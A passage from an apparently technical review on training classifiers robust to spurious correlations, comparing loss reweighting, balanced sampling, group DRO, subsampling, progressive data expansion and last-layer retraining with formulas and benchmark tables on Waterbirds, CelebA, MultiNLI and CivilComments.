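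Becker and colleagues also suggest why suppression does harm on small datasets. A network that cannot use the details of single images has to rely on what the images of a class share, which in a small sample may be a coincidence. Bayat and colleagues describe almost the reverse, a network that relies on a spurious feature because it can memorise the exceptions. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on what the images in the training batches have in common. In ordinary Waterbirds batches, most waterbirds share a water background, so a network that cannot memorise the exceptions may get them wrong. In group-balanced batches the background does not predict the class, so a network that cannot memorise has to rely more on the bird. This may be why strong weight decay hurt ERM and helped group DRO.

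## Would weighting the loss instead of repeating examples avoid the problem?

With upweighting, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears once per epoch instead of about 21 times, but its loss counts about 21 times as much, so the small groups have just as much influence. The evidence suggests that the model memorises them just as readily.

### The same average gradient with more noise

An ordinary batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains an average of 1.5 waterbirds on land, compared with 32 in a balanced batch. About 22 per cent of ordinary batches contain none, and about 6 per cent contain four or more. With upweighting, this group therefore contributes nothing to the gradient in many steps and a very large amount in others.

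An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, calculated how much noise this adds. Write $a_g$ for the share that group $g$ should have in the loss, $f_g$ for its share of the data and $L_g$ for its average loss. If all examples in a group have the same gradient, the average squared length of the gradient from a single draw is

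$$\sum_g a_g \lVert\nabla L_g\rVert^2 \;\text{ with balanced draws}, \qquad \sum_g \frac{a_g^2}{f_g}\lVert\nabla L_g\rVert^2 \;\text{ with weights}$$

The average gradient is the same in both cases, so any difference between these sums is noise. For waterbirds on land, $a_g$ is 0.25 and $f_g$ is 0.0117, so the group's term is 21 times as large with weighting as with repeated examples. If the gradients of all four groups had the same length, the sum would be about seven times as large with weighting.

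This noise can make training unstable. An and colleagues give an example with one parameter and two minima, where the better minimum depends on a group that should count for 60 per cent of the loss but makes up only 10 per cent of the data. Balanced sampling keeps the model near the better minimum at any learning rate up to 2. Weighting the loss does so only up to $2f/a$, or about 0.33, where $f$ is the group's share of the data and $a$ is its intended share of the loss. At a rate of 0.5, each draw from the rare group carries the model past the minimum to twice its previous distance. A model that starts 0.1 away crosses over to the worse minimum after five such draws and stays there. Even at small learning rates, the noise makes the model more likely to end up at the worse minimum.

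For a group as rare as the waterbirds on land, training on one weighted example at a time would lower the highest stable learning rate by a factor of 21. Batches of 128 average out most of the noise, so the calculated limit is only 1.6 times lower than with balanced draws. Upweighting should therefore not allow faster training on Waterbirds, but it need not require much slower training.

An and colleagues also compared the methods on small practical tasks. One was to predict which bank customers would take out a term deposit, where refusals outnumbered acceptances by about eight to one. They scored how well each model ranked the customers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Balanced draws scored 0.952, weights 0.931 and ordinary training 0.928. The result favours repeating examples, but it provides little evidence about memorisation or spurious features. Their theory can't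 be used to study memorisation because it gives every member of a group the same loss.

### Does one heavy exposure cause less memorisation than many light ones?

One heavily weighted exposure can fit an image more closely than many ordinary ones. If each ordinary draw raises an image's margin by 0.4 times its residual, the residual shrinks as the margin grows. After 21 draws the margin is about 2.0, and the model gives the right label a probability of 88 per cent. A single draw with a weight of 21 uses the initial residual of 0.5 for the whole step, which raises the margin to 4.2 and the probability to 98.5 per cent. At very small learning rates the difference disappears, because the residual hardly changes between draws.

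Upweighting does remove another factor in Deng and colleagues' explanation, which is unseen majority data. It uses ordinary shuffled batches, so the model has seen all the majority data after one epoch. If unseen majority data caused the harm, upweighting should be safe from the second epoch onwards.

In class-balancing experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, weighting the loss led to the same collapse as balanced sampling, so the collapse does not require repeating rare examples or leaving majority images unseen. The more likely cause is that both methods give rare examples a large share of the average gradient. These experiments balanced classes, not groups, so a direct test with group weights could give a different result.

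### Why weights fade in long training

If a model can classify every training example correctly, weights eventually stop affecting which classifier it learns. The reason lies in the cross-entropy loss, which is close to $e^{-z}$ when the margin $z$ is large. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \log w)}$$

An example with weight $w$ therefore has the same loss as an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by $\log w$. The largest Waterbirds group is 62.5 times the size of the smallest, and a weight of 62.5 is equivalent to reducing the margin by about 4.1. This reduction matters less as the margin grows, since it is most of a margin of 5 but only 8 per cent of a margin of 50.

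Margins do keep growing, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved for linear models. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the parameters are

$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-margin classifier and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. Weights change only $\rho(t)$, so their effect on the direction of $\theta$ fades as $\log t$ grows. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that a weight of 3 is the same as three copies of the example. Weights therefore leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, just as repeated draws do.

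The fading is extremely slow in theory. An offset of 4.1 is a tenth of the margin only once the margin reaches 41. That takes about $6 \times 10^{17}$ steps according to the formula, ignoring constants for the learning rate and the data, which is far more than any real run.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed that weights affect how fast a linear model approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Their bound on the remaining distance is proportional to

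$$\frac{\log n + D(p^* \,\Vert\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $M$ limits the size of the weights $w$, and $\gamma^*$ is the widest margin. The vector $p^*$ describes how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin classifier, and $D$ measures how far $w$ is from $p^*$. Giving more weight to the examples closest to the boundary makes $D$ smaller and can speed up convergence.

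This could be a disadvantage for balanced training. In the two-group linear model with $S = 400$, $c = 1$ and $s = 5$, the small group accounts for 47 per cent of $p^*$, close to the 50 per cent that balancing gives it. Balancing may therefore lead the model sooner to a classifier that fails on new small-group examples. But the bound is only an upper limit, so it cannot establish that this happens.

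### Do weights fade in real networks?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of class weights faded as training continued. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

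On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted networks also gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, which raises the first figure by removing some random variation. Even so, very different weights had little lasting effect.

The effect of the weights took much longer to fade than a normal training run lasts. The proportions began to converge only long after the networks had fitted every training image. The predictions of a language model that researchers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs took more than 100 to settle. In a network with batch normalisation, the kind used for Waterbirds and CelebA, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs. An L2 penalty also preserved part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly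 switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and also found that the effect appeared early and later disappeared.

Memorisation is probably a second reason why weights lose their effect in networks. A network can give a heavily weighted image its extra margin by memorising it, which lowers the weighted loss without changing predictions on new images. This could explain why fading appeared after 1,000 epochs, or 625,000 steps, even though the logarithm of 625,000 is only about 13. Byrd and Lipton did not measure memorisation, so this explanation is a guess.

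Earlier theorems did not cover methods such as group DRO, which change their weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to these methods. With squared loss, every update to a linear model is a combination of the training inputs, whatever the weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination leads to a model that fits every example exactly. Every weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore ends at that same model, if all runs start from the same parameters.

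A similar result has been proved for very wide networks, as long as the loss weights settle at values above zero and the learning rate is small enough. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to lower training performance substantially. This agrees with the experiments on strong weight decay, where group DRO outperformed ERM once the models could no longer fit all the training data.

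### A loss that preserves the weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the exponential tail of the cross-entropy loss. They replace it with a tail that falls more slowly, such as $1/z^\alpha$ for margins $z$ above 1. With $\alpha = 1$, a weight of 62.5 has the same effect on the loss as dividing the margin by 62.5. With an exponential tail, the weight would instead be equivalent to subtracting a fixed amount from the margin, which matters less as margins grow.

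They proved that, for linear models, the final classifier then depends on the weights. In an example with very unequal classes, the maximum-margin classifier had an error of at least one eighth, while the new loss brought the error close to zero as the data grew. This required the weight on the smaller class to grow with the cube of the imbalance, so weights that only balanced the classes would have been too small.

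They also trained networks on 2 per cent of CelebA, which left only 33 blond men, until the networks fitted every training image.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| Upweighting | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| New loss, with tuned weights | 53.3% | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 60.4% | 2.4 |
| New loss with group DRO | 66.5% | 1.9 |
| Subsampling | 72.1% | 8.6 |

The entries for ERM and upweighting are identical, including their standard errors, which may be a copying mistake. However, their average accuracies on a test set with equal groups were also very close, at 79.6 and 79.3 per cent. The new loss restored part of the effect of weighting but still performed much worse than subsampling, which used only about 130 images and gave results that varied widely between runs.

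Early stopping helped more than the new loss. It raised the average accuracy of ordinary upweighting on the same test set from 79.3 to 84.9 per cent, while the new loss reached 82.7 per cent with squared weights and no early stopping. Preserving the effect of the weights therefore solves only part of the problem, because a model can still fit the upweighted examples partly by memorising them.

### Why discarding data works where weighting fails

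In their study of overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues explain why subsampling works with an argument close to the geometric one by Nagarajan and colleagues. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that achieve a given margin on every example, and memorising an example makes those weights larger.

A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the small-group examples, so the squared size of its weights grows with the number of those examples. A model that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise every example for which that feature is unclear, so the squared size of its weights grows with the whole dataset. If the majority is large enough and the spurious feature clear enough, the model that relies on the spurious feature needs smaller weights.

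Their theorem gives conditions under which the maximum-margin classifier gets at most a third of new worst-group examples right, while a model without noise features gets more than three quarters right. The conditions are extreme and require at least 99.95 per cent of the data to be in the majority groups. In simulations with a 90 per cent majority, worst-group accuracy also fell, from 71.5 per cent in the best small model to about 45 per cent in very large ones. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than small ones.

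Unlike weighting, removing majority examples makes it cheaper to rely on the core feature, while the number of exceptions stays the same.

Results on real images are consistent with this account. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues varied the width of a network trained on the reweighted loss. The narrowest network reached 74.4 per cent accuracy on the worst group, and networks wide enough to fit all the training data fell below 40 per cent. With subsampling, a wide network reached 84.9 per cent. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed network. A small classifier trained with the reweighted loss reached 73.4 per cent, while classifiers that fitted all the data reached 57.6 per cent at best.

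### Order of learning or end of training?

Deng and colleagues' account also involves memorised small groups, but it attributes the failure to the order of learning, in which the model fits the small groups first and the majority then takes over. The theory of fading weights attributes the failure to the end of training, when the classifier depends only on which distinct examples are in the training set. Under cross-entropy, the maximum-margin result holds from any starting point and at any sufficiently small learning rate.

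The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change to balanced training | If the order of learning causes the failure | If the end point causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate and train for longer | Lasting improvement | Delay only |
| Start from a model trained on the majority | Improvement | Same end point |
| Use weights instead of repeated draws | Improvement, because no majority data stays unseen | Same end point |
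| Subsample the majority | Improvement | Improvement |

The collapse under upweighting and the decline in slow runs favour the end-point explanation. On CelebA, group DRO and ERM also reached the same worst-group accuracy once both had fitted the data.

The timing fits the end-point theory less well. Idrissi and colleagues' best balanced-sampling runs on Waterbirds peaked after about three epochs at a very low learning rate, when an offset of 4.1 was probably still large compared with the margins. Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of loss weights fade only long after their networks had fitted all the data. So something must harm balanced training well before the end-point theory applies. Unequal memorisation can do this. The two-group linear model fails while its small-group training examples are still only partly fitted. The two explanations may describe different stages, where early memorisation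 starts the decline and the bias towards small model weights prevents a recovery.

### Do adaptive weights help?

Group DRO might limit memorisation because it reduces the weight of a group the model already fits. Suppose the small groups have a loss of 0.01, the majority groups have a loss of 0.51, and the step size for the weights is 0.1. If Group DRO updates every group's weight at each step, the ratio of a small group's weight to a majority group's halves in about 14 steps. If there are two groups of each kind and all four start with a weight of a quarter, each small group's weight falls to a sixth and each majority group's weight rises to a third in that time.

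The lower weight slows memorisation of the small groups by a third, but it also gives the majority more influence. With the residuals of 0.01 and 0.4 that correspond to these losses, the net push towards the spurious feature rises from 0.195 to 0.263. If the model then relies more on the background, the small groups' losses rise and their weights recover. Group DRO thus tends to equalise training losses. Because its weights depend only on those losses, it treats a small group with a low loss the same way whether the model recognises the birds or has memorised the photographs.

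Few published curves show how the weights change during training. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the group DRO algorithm, plot each group's accuracy but not its weight. Zhai and colleagues plot the weights for a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The weights settled at positive values, and the model ended up the same as under ERM. This example illustrates the theorem but does not show whether group DRO reduces the weight of a memorised group in a large network.

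Accuracy figures provide indirect evidence. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues reached 77.7 per cent worst-group accuracy with group DRO, 66.4 per cent with ERM and 64.8 per cent with fixed balanced sampling. Group DRO and fixed balanced sampling both repeat each example in the smallest group about 68 times over three epochs, so the 12.9-point gap between them must come from the weights, not the number of exposures. Idrissi and colleagues found a gap of 8.4 points.

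Sagawa and colleagues suggest that fixed sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. They write that training accuracy on that group was extremely low, but presumably mean training error. If so, reducing the weight of a group the model has already fitted can help. But the benefit may not come from less memorisation, because adaptive weights also direct more training towards groups that are harder to learn. Plotting each group's weight and loss during training on MultiNLI would help separate these effects.

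The comparison is less clear on the image datasets because group DRO's lead there may come partly from its adjustment for group size, which Sagawa and colleagues did not use on MultiNLI.

Adaptive weights can also reach solutions that no fixed weights produce. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, so that it has no separate local minima, some set of fixed weights gives the group DRO solution, but neural networks do not have convex losses. In a non-convex example with two data points, all fixed weights gave a worst loss of 1.0, while the lowest possible was 0.6. Even where suitable fixed weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

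A limit on how far the weights can move would keep a fitted group from losing nearly all its influence. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, add a penalty for moving away from a chosen set of weights $\hat\pi$. For fixed losses, the best weights under this penalty are

$$\pi_g \propto \hat\pi_g\, e^{L_g/\lambda}$$

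where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With equal starting weights, $\lambda = 1$ and the losses of 0.01 and 0.51, a majority group would get at most 1.65 times the weight of a small group. In group DRO, the ratio would keep growing for as long as the gap in losses lasted. The penalty was designed to stop all the weight from collapsing onto a single group, and the tasks on which Feoktistov and colleagues tested it include unbalanced data and adversarial attacks. It limits how much influence a memorised group can lose, but it does not make the model learn anything more general from that group.

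## How can a model learn from all the majority data without over-repeating the small groups?

Group-balanced sampling keeps all the majority data, but it shows the model each small-group image far more often than each majority image. The alternatives discard majority data, add it in stages, or restrict the balancing to one part of the network.

### Subsampling

Subsampling does not repeat any group more than another. Idrissi and colleagues tuned both subsampling and the methods that keep all the data, and found that they reached similar worst-group accuracy on three of four datasets.

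| Dataset | Group-balanced sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 87.1 ± 3.4% |
| CelebA | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 86.9 ± 1.1% |
| MultiNLI | 69.6 ± 1.0% | 68.9 ± 0.8% | 78.0 ± 0.7% |
| CivilComments | 72.0 ± 1.9% | 71.8 ± 1.4% | 69.9 ± 1.2% |

Subsampling also had a shorter median epoch, at 5 minutes compared with 33 for balanced sampling and 39 for group DRO. But an epoch of subsampling is only one pass over the reduced dataset, and the best model may need many more of them. The next table shows the length of an epoch multiplied by the epoch at which each method's best model stopped.

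| Dataset | Group-balanced sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 14,000 examples | 39,000 | 29,000 |
| CelebA | 1,009,000 | 45,000 | 2,507,000 |
| MultiNLI | 412,000 | 51,000 | 1,113,000 |
| CivilComments | 807,000 | 163,000 | 1,130,000 |

Subsampling processed nearly three times as many images as balanced sampling before reaching its best model on Waterbirds, but only 1/22 as many on CelebA. These totals make methods that peak early look more efficient than they are in practice, because nobody knows the best epoch in advance. Idrissi and colleagues ran every Waterbirds model for 360 epochs, and over a fixed number of epochs subsampling keeps the full advantage of processing fewer images per epoch.

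Subsampling is also less sensitive to how the final model is chosen. Selecting models by average validation accuracy, without using group labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 17.2 for balanced sampling.

The drawback of subsampling is that it discards data. In the Waterbirds runs by Deng and colleagues, subsampling reached 89.2 per cent average accuracy, 4 points below slow group DRO. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 64.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 69.4 per cent and 0.9 points for group DRO. The result can therefore depend heavily on the run, including which examples are kept.

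### Why discarding data can help

Learning theory usually predicts that more data lowers the error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to explain why discarding data can lower the error on the worst-performing group.

Their argument concerns the maximum-margin classifier, which lies equally far from the two classes. Only the outermost examples of each class affect its position, and a larger group has more extreme outermost examples. If a feature is normally distributed, the largest of 56 values is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 3,498 is about 3.6 above. The majority group therefore extends further towards the boundary and tilts it.

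A rough calculation gives the size of the tilt. Treat each group as a ball whose radius is its reach, $R_{\text{maj}}$ or $R_{\text{small}}$. Unless the spurious feature is very weak, the boundary is equally far from both balls of a class when

$$\text{spurious margin} = \frac{R_{\text{maj}} - R_{\text{small}}}{2}$$

For the largest and smallest Waterbirds groups, this difference is about 0.65 standard deviations. The formula matches the result for the two-group linear model, except that reach replaces the memorised margin. Subsampling removes the difference by making the groups equally large.

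Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, when the difference in reach is large enough, the classifier converges to the one it would learn without the small groups. In that case the majority ball contains the small one. For this to happen with Waterbirds group sizes, the centres of the two backgrounds would have to be less than 1.3 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the background alone would identify the majority group only about 74 per cent of the time, so the theorem covers weak spurious features better than strong ones. In their example with normal distributions, the weight on the spurious feature is at most about 41 per cent of the weight on the core feature.

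If the features have no tails, as in a uniform distribution, both groups extend almost equally far and discarding data makes no difference. But the strongest feature in a trained Waterbirds network has tails.

The proofs compare subsampling with empirical risk minimization (ERM). Repeating an example does not change the maximum-margin classifier, so the conclusion about ERM also applies to balanced sampling when the model is trained to convergence.

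They retrained only the final layer of an ordinary network. Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63 to 88 per cent on Waterbirds and from 36 to 83 per cent on CelebA. When they reduced the network's 2,048 features to four, the gains were almost the same, from 66 to 89 and from 40 to 83 per cent. A linear layer with four inputs cannot memorise dozens of exceptions one by one, so much of subsampling's advantage over ERM must come from removing the spurious correlation rather than from preventing memorisation in that layer.

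### Progressive Data Expansion

Deng and colleagues designed Progressive Data Expansion to start from a balanced subsample and still use the remaining data. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. Subsample every group to 56 images, which gives a warm-up set of 224.
2. Train on this set for 140 passes at a learning rate of 0.01.
3. Add 10 random unused images, taking similar numbers from each group where possible.
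4. Train for 10 passes over the enlarged set at a learning rate of 0.0001, then add another 10 images, and so on.
5. Keep the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

The method reached 90.3 per cent worst-group accuracy at epoch 8.9 on average, while group DRO on its slow schedule took 92 epochs to reach 86.7 per cent. On all three datasets, worst-group accuracy rose between the end of warm-up and the final model. The last column below is calculated from the published settings and the average best epoch.

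| Dataset | Worst group, warm-up | Worst group, final | Average, warm-up | Average, final | Images or comments used by the best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 274 of 4,795 |
| CelebA | 87.8% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% | 5,598 of 162,770 |
| CivilComments | 67.7% | 71.5% | 78.8% | 86.3% | 17,305 of 269,038 |

The best models trained with Progressive Data Expansion used only 3 to 6 per cent of the training data. On Waterbirds, the warm-up takes 6.5 ordinary epochs, leaving 2.4 epochs, enough for only five additions of images. Adding all the images at this pace would take about 2,400 epochs. In practice, the method is closer to subsampling with a few extra images than to training on all the majority data.

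It is also unclear how much the extra data contributes. The CelebA model had typically received only 50 new images when it reached its best accuracy, which seems too few to explain a gain of 3.2 points. On Waterbirds, the learning rate falls by a factor of 100 after warm-up, and that alone can improve a model by letting its weights settle. A useful control would be to continue training on the warm-up set at the lower rate without adding data, but Deng and colleagues do not report one.

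### Why late majority data does not bring the spurious feature back

Part of the answer is that so few majority images are added. Even if all 50 images added on Waterbirds came from the majority groups, those groups would make up 59 per cent of the training set, compared with 95 per cent under ERM. By the condition in Deng and colleagues' theorem, a network starting from scratch would then learn the spurious feature first only if it were about 1.8 times as strong as the core feature, whereas at 95 per cent, being 4 per cent stronger is enough.

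Warm-up also gives the core feature an advantage. In their theory, a feature's alignment grows at a rate proportional to the square of its current value. If warm-up has made the core alignment ten times the spurious one, the core alignment grows a hundred times as much per step, given the same growth constant. Warm-up also lowers the residuals of new majority images, since a model that already recognises landbirds has little to learn from another landbird image. This advantage should last as long as the model relies on the core feature to fit its training data.

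Deng and colleagues put more emphasis on momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps:

$$g \leftarrow \gamma g + (1-\gamma)\nabla L, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$$

They argue that $g$ still contains the core feature when new data arrives and so strengthens that feature's further growth. To test this, they varied the schedule in a simulation where 98 per cent of examples belonged to the majority. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

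| How the remaining data arrives | Momentum kept | Momentum reset after warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| In small additions | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| All at once | 74.2% | 67.7% |

The pace of the additions mattered far more than momentum. Adding all the data at once lowered performance by about 19 points, while resetting momentum lowered it by 0.5 points with small additions and 6.5 points when all the data was added at once. Adding enough majority data at once late in training can therefore make the model rely on the spurious feature again.

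On Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues found that a reset made accuracy fall quickly. Momentum alone can't easily explain this. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value in their simulation, the gradient left over from warm-up moves the model only as far as nine more steps would, and it would have shrunk to about 2 per cent of its original size by the second addition.

The number of images added at a time had less effect on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9 per cent with 5 images, 90.3 with 10 and 88.1 with 50. Average accuracy rose from 92.4 per cent with 10 images to 93.4 with 50, as one would expect if the model began to rely more on the background.

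### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues combine subsampling and balanced sampling. They discard examples from the larger class until the ratio between the classes falls to a chosen value, then draw balanced batches from what is left. A ratio of 1:1 gives plain subsampling, and the original ratio gives plain balanced sampling.

The best ratio on Waterbirds was 2:1, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1 per cent. This ratio keeps 2,226 of the 3,682 landbirds, and the model trains on each waterbird twice as often as each remaining landbird, instead of 3.3 times as often. On CivilComments, where non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by nearly eight to one, a ratio of 3:1 reached 77.6 per cent. On both datasets, the mixture beat subsampling alone and balanced sampling alone. On CelebA, plain subsampling remained best at 74.1 per cent, although the mixture made the collapse under balanced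 sampling much less severe.

The difference comes from the makeup of the larger class. In Waterbirds, subsampling the landbirds to 1,113 images shrinks the already small group of landbirds on water from 184 images to about 56. The larger class in CelebA, people without blond hair, contains two big groups of similar size, so discarding most of their images does little harm.

LaBonte and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and drawing the larger class twice as often. This did worse because the batches were no longer balanced. They trained without early stopping, so their accuracies are not comparable with those of Idrissi and colleagues or Deng and colleagues.

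The same idea could apply to groups. With a limit of five times the smallest group, Waterbirds would keep 800 images, and no image would come up more than five times as often as another. The two-group linear model suggests that such a limit would help only a little. There, the ratio of spurious to core margin is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{small}}} - \frac{1}{n_{\text{maj}}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{small}}}\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

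where $c$ is the size of the majority group divided by that of the small group. A limit of 2 halves this quantity, but a limit of 5 still leaves 80 per cent of it. Most of the harm appears as soon as the groups are moderately unequal. The linear model gives no credit for a wider variety of majority images, however, so it cannot tell which limit would work best on real photographs.

### Retraining only the last layer

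Another approach is to learn the features from all the data and balance the groups only afterwards. Last-layer retraining starts with ordinary ERM, which draws every image equally often. It then freezes everything except the final linear layer, which turns the features into a prediction, and retrains that layer from scratch on separate data. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting, this data contains equal numbers of images from each group.

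The model can thus learn features from the majority images without repeating any small group more than the others. This approach relies on ERM having learned features of the birds as well as the backgrounds, even if its own final layer overweights the backgrounds.

Retraining the final layer on balanced data works better when the network has not already trained on that data. In the figures Deng and colleagues collected, retraining on a balanced part of the training set reached worst-group accuracies of 90.2 per cent on Waterbirds, 80.7 on CelebA and 58.0 on CivilComments. With validation data, it reached 92.9, 88.3 and 70.1 per cent. This fits the concern about memorisation, since a new final layer can fit the training set without relying much on the core feature if the network's features already identify single training images.

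In December 2025, Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining had sometimes helped even when the separate data seemed as unbalanced as the training set. They first suspected that ERM collapses each class's features towards a mean dominated by the majority, and that retraining then finds a maximum-margin classifier that is fairer across groups. But they found that the features had not collapsed by the end of normal training, and that the new layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The second finding also weakens the end-point explanation for balanced sampling, because the final layer is a linear model, where the theory holds most directly.

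Group balance explained the results better. Hill and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and varied the size of the small groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the majority groups, separately for the first stage and for retraining. Retraining tended to beat ERM only when the retraining data were better balanced than the training set. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with the worst-group accuracy of ERM at the same group ratio.

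They also found that retraining could repair a badly balanced first stage. Upweighting the smaller class in CelebA led to poor worst-group accuracy, but training a new final layer with class balancing raised it to the level of the best ERM model. This suggests that much of the damage from this kind of balancing is in how the network uses its features rather than in the features themselves. On MultiNLI, however, ERM did better than any version of retraining.

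### Learning a weight for each example

Equal group weights may not be the best choice for the final layer either. In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a small set of examples with group labels to determine how much weight each of the other examples should get.

They train the network with ERM on most of the training data and hold back a part, for example 10 per cent. They then fit a new final layer to the held-back examples, measure its loss on each group in a labelled target set, and adjust the examples' weights to reduce the highest losses. Fitting and adjustment alternate. To find out how the weight $w_i$ of one example affects the target loss, they use an influence function:

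$$\frac{dL_{\text{target}}}{dw_i} = -\nabla L_{\text{target}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The two gradients show whether fitting example $i$ also helps the target set. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and accounts for how far the refitted layer will move. It is practical to compute because only the final layer changes. An L2 penalty on that layer ensures that there is a single best solution and that the weights still affect it.

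Qiao and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies, taking the figures for the two other methods from earlier work:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-based weights | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| The same, without $H$ | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |

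The clearest gain over deep feature reweighting is on MultiNLI. The best weights raised the share of the small groups but did not make the groups equal. The weights also differed widely within each group, which lets the method ignore bad examples. When Qiao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled up to 40 per cent of the held-back examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because mislabelled small-group examples received weights near zero. Group-balanced sampling would repeat such an example as often as any other in its group.

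The method lowers average accuracy, and it needs two separate labelled sets, one for adjusting the weights and one for choosing the model. Using the same set for both led to overfitting.

### Using each group's full data budget

A sampler could also take larger samples from larger groups and average within each group, without having to repeat any example. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues analyse two such plans in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, for a setting where group $i$ can supply only $n_i$ examples.

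Their first plan runs for $n_1$ rounds, where $n_1$ is the size of the largest group. In each round, it draws from group $i$ with probability $n_i/n_1$, so small groups appear in their natural proportion. The bound on the error shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{n_1 \log m}/n_i$. With Waterbirds group sizes, this term would be 62.5 times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

The second plan draws from every group in every batch, in proportion to its size. On Waterbirds, each batch would contain one waterbird on land, about 3 landbirds on water, 19 waterbirds on water and 62 landbirds on land. After 56 batches, the model would have trained on every image once. For a group with $n_i$ examples, where $n_i$ is at most $n_m^2$ and $n_m$ is the size of the smallest group, the error bound shrinks at a rate of $(\log m)/\sqrt{n_i}$, which is nearly the best possible rate for learning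 from that group alone.

This plan repeats all examples equally often, but they still have unequal influence. If the groups have equal weight, the single waterbird on land in a batch counts as much as all 62 landbirds on land together, as it would with upweighting. The plan avoids much of the noise of ordinary upweighting because the number of examples from each group stays the same from batch to batch.

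Zhang and colleagues also multiply each group's loss by a factor that grows with the group's size. By their formula, the factor would be 1 for waterbirds on land and about 4.4 for landbirds on land. This pushes the model towards a lower loss on groups with more data, whereas the group-size adjustment by Sagawa and colleagues pushes it towards a lower training loss on the smallest group. Zhang and colleagues want the model to learn as much as possible from each group's data, even if the groups end up with unequal errors.

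Their proofs assume convex losses and a new example at every draw, so they do not cover a network trained repeatedly on the same 56 images.

### Do the groups have to be equal?

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, ask whether equal group sizes are the only good choice. They model a core feature and a spurious feature with normal distributions. They then find the linear classifier that is most accurate on a training set with given group proportions, and calculate its average accuracy across groups, weighting each group equally.

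When the two features are equally clear, balanced data gives an average of 92.1 per cent. Of the 117,649 combinations of group sizes tested, the best tenth all scored at least 91.8 per cent, and many of these were clearly unbalanced. The reported results on variants of Waterbirds include similar near-ties.

In this model, the classifier maximises accuracy on its training proportions, so on a balanced test other proportions can match balanced training but not exceed it. The average also hides larger differences between groups. By the same formulas, a training set with 64.5 per cent in the majority groups scores 91.8 per cent on average but 89.7 per cent on the worst group, compared with 92.1 per cent under balance.

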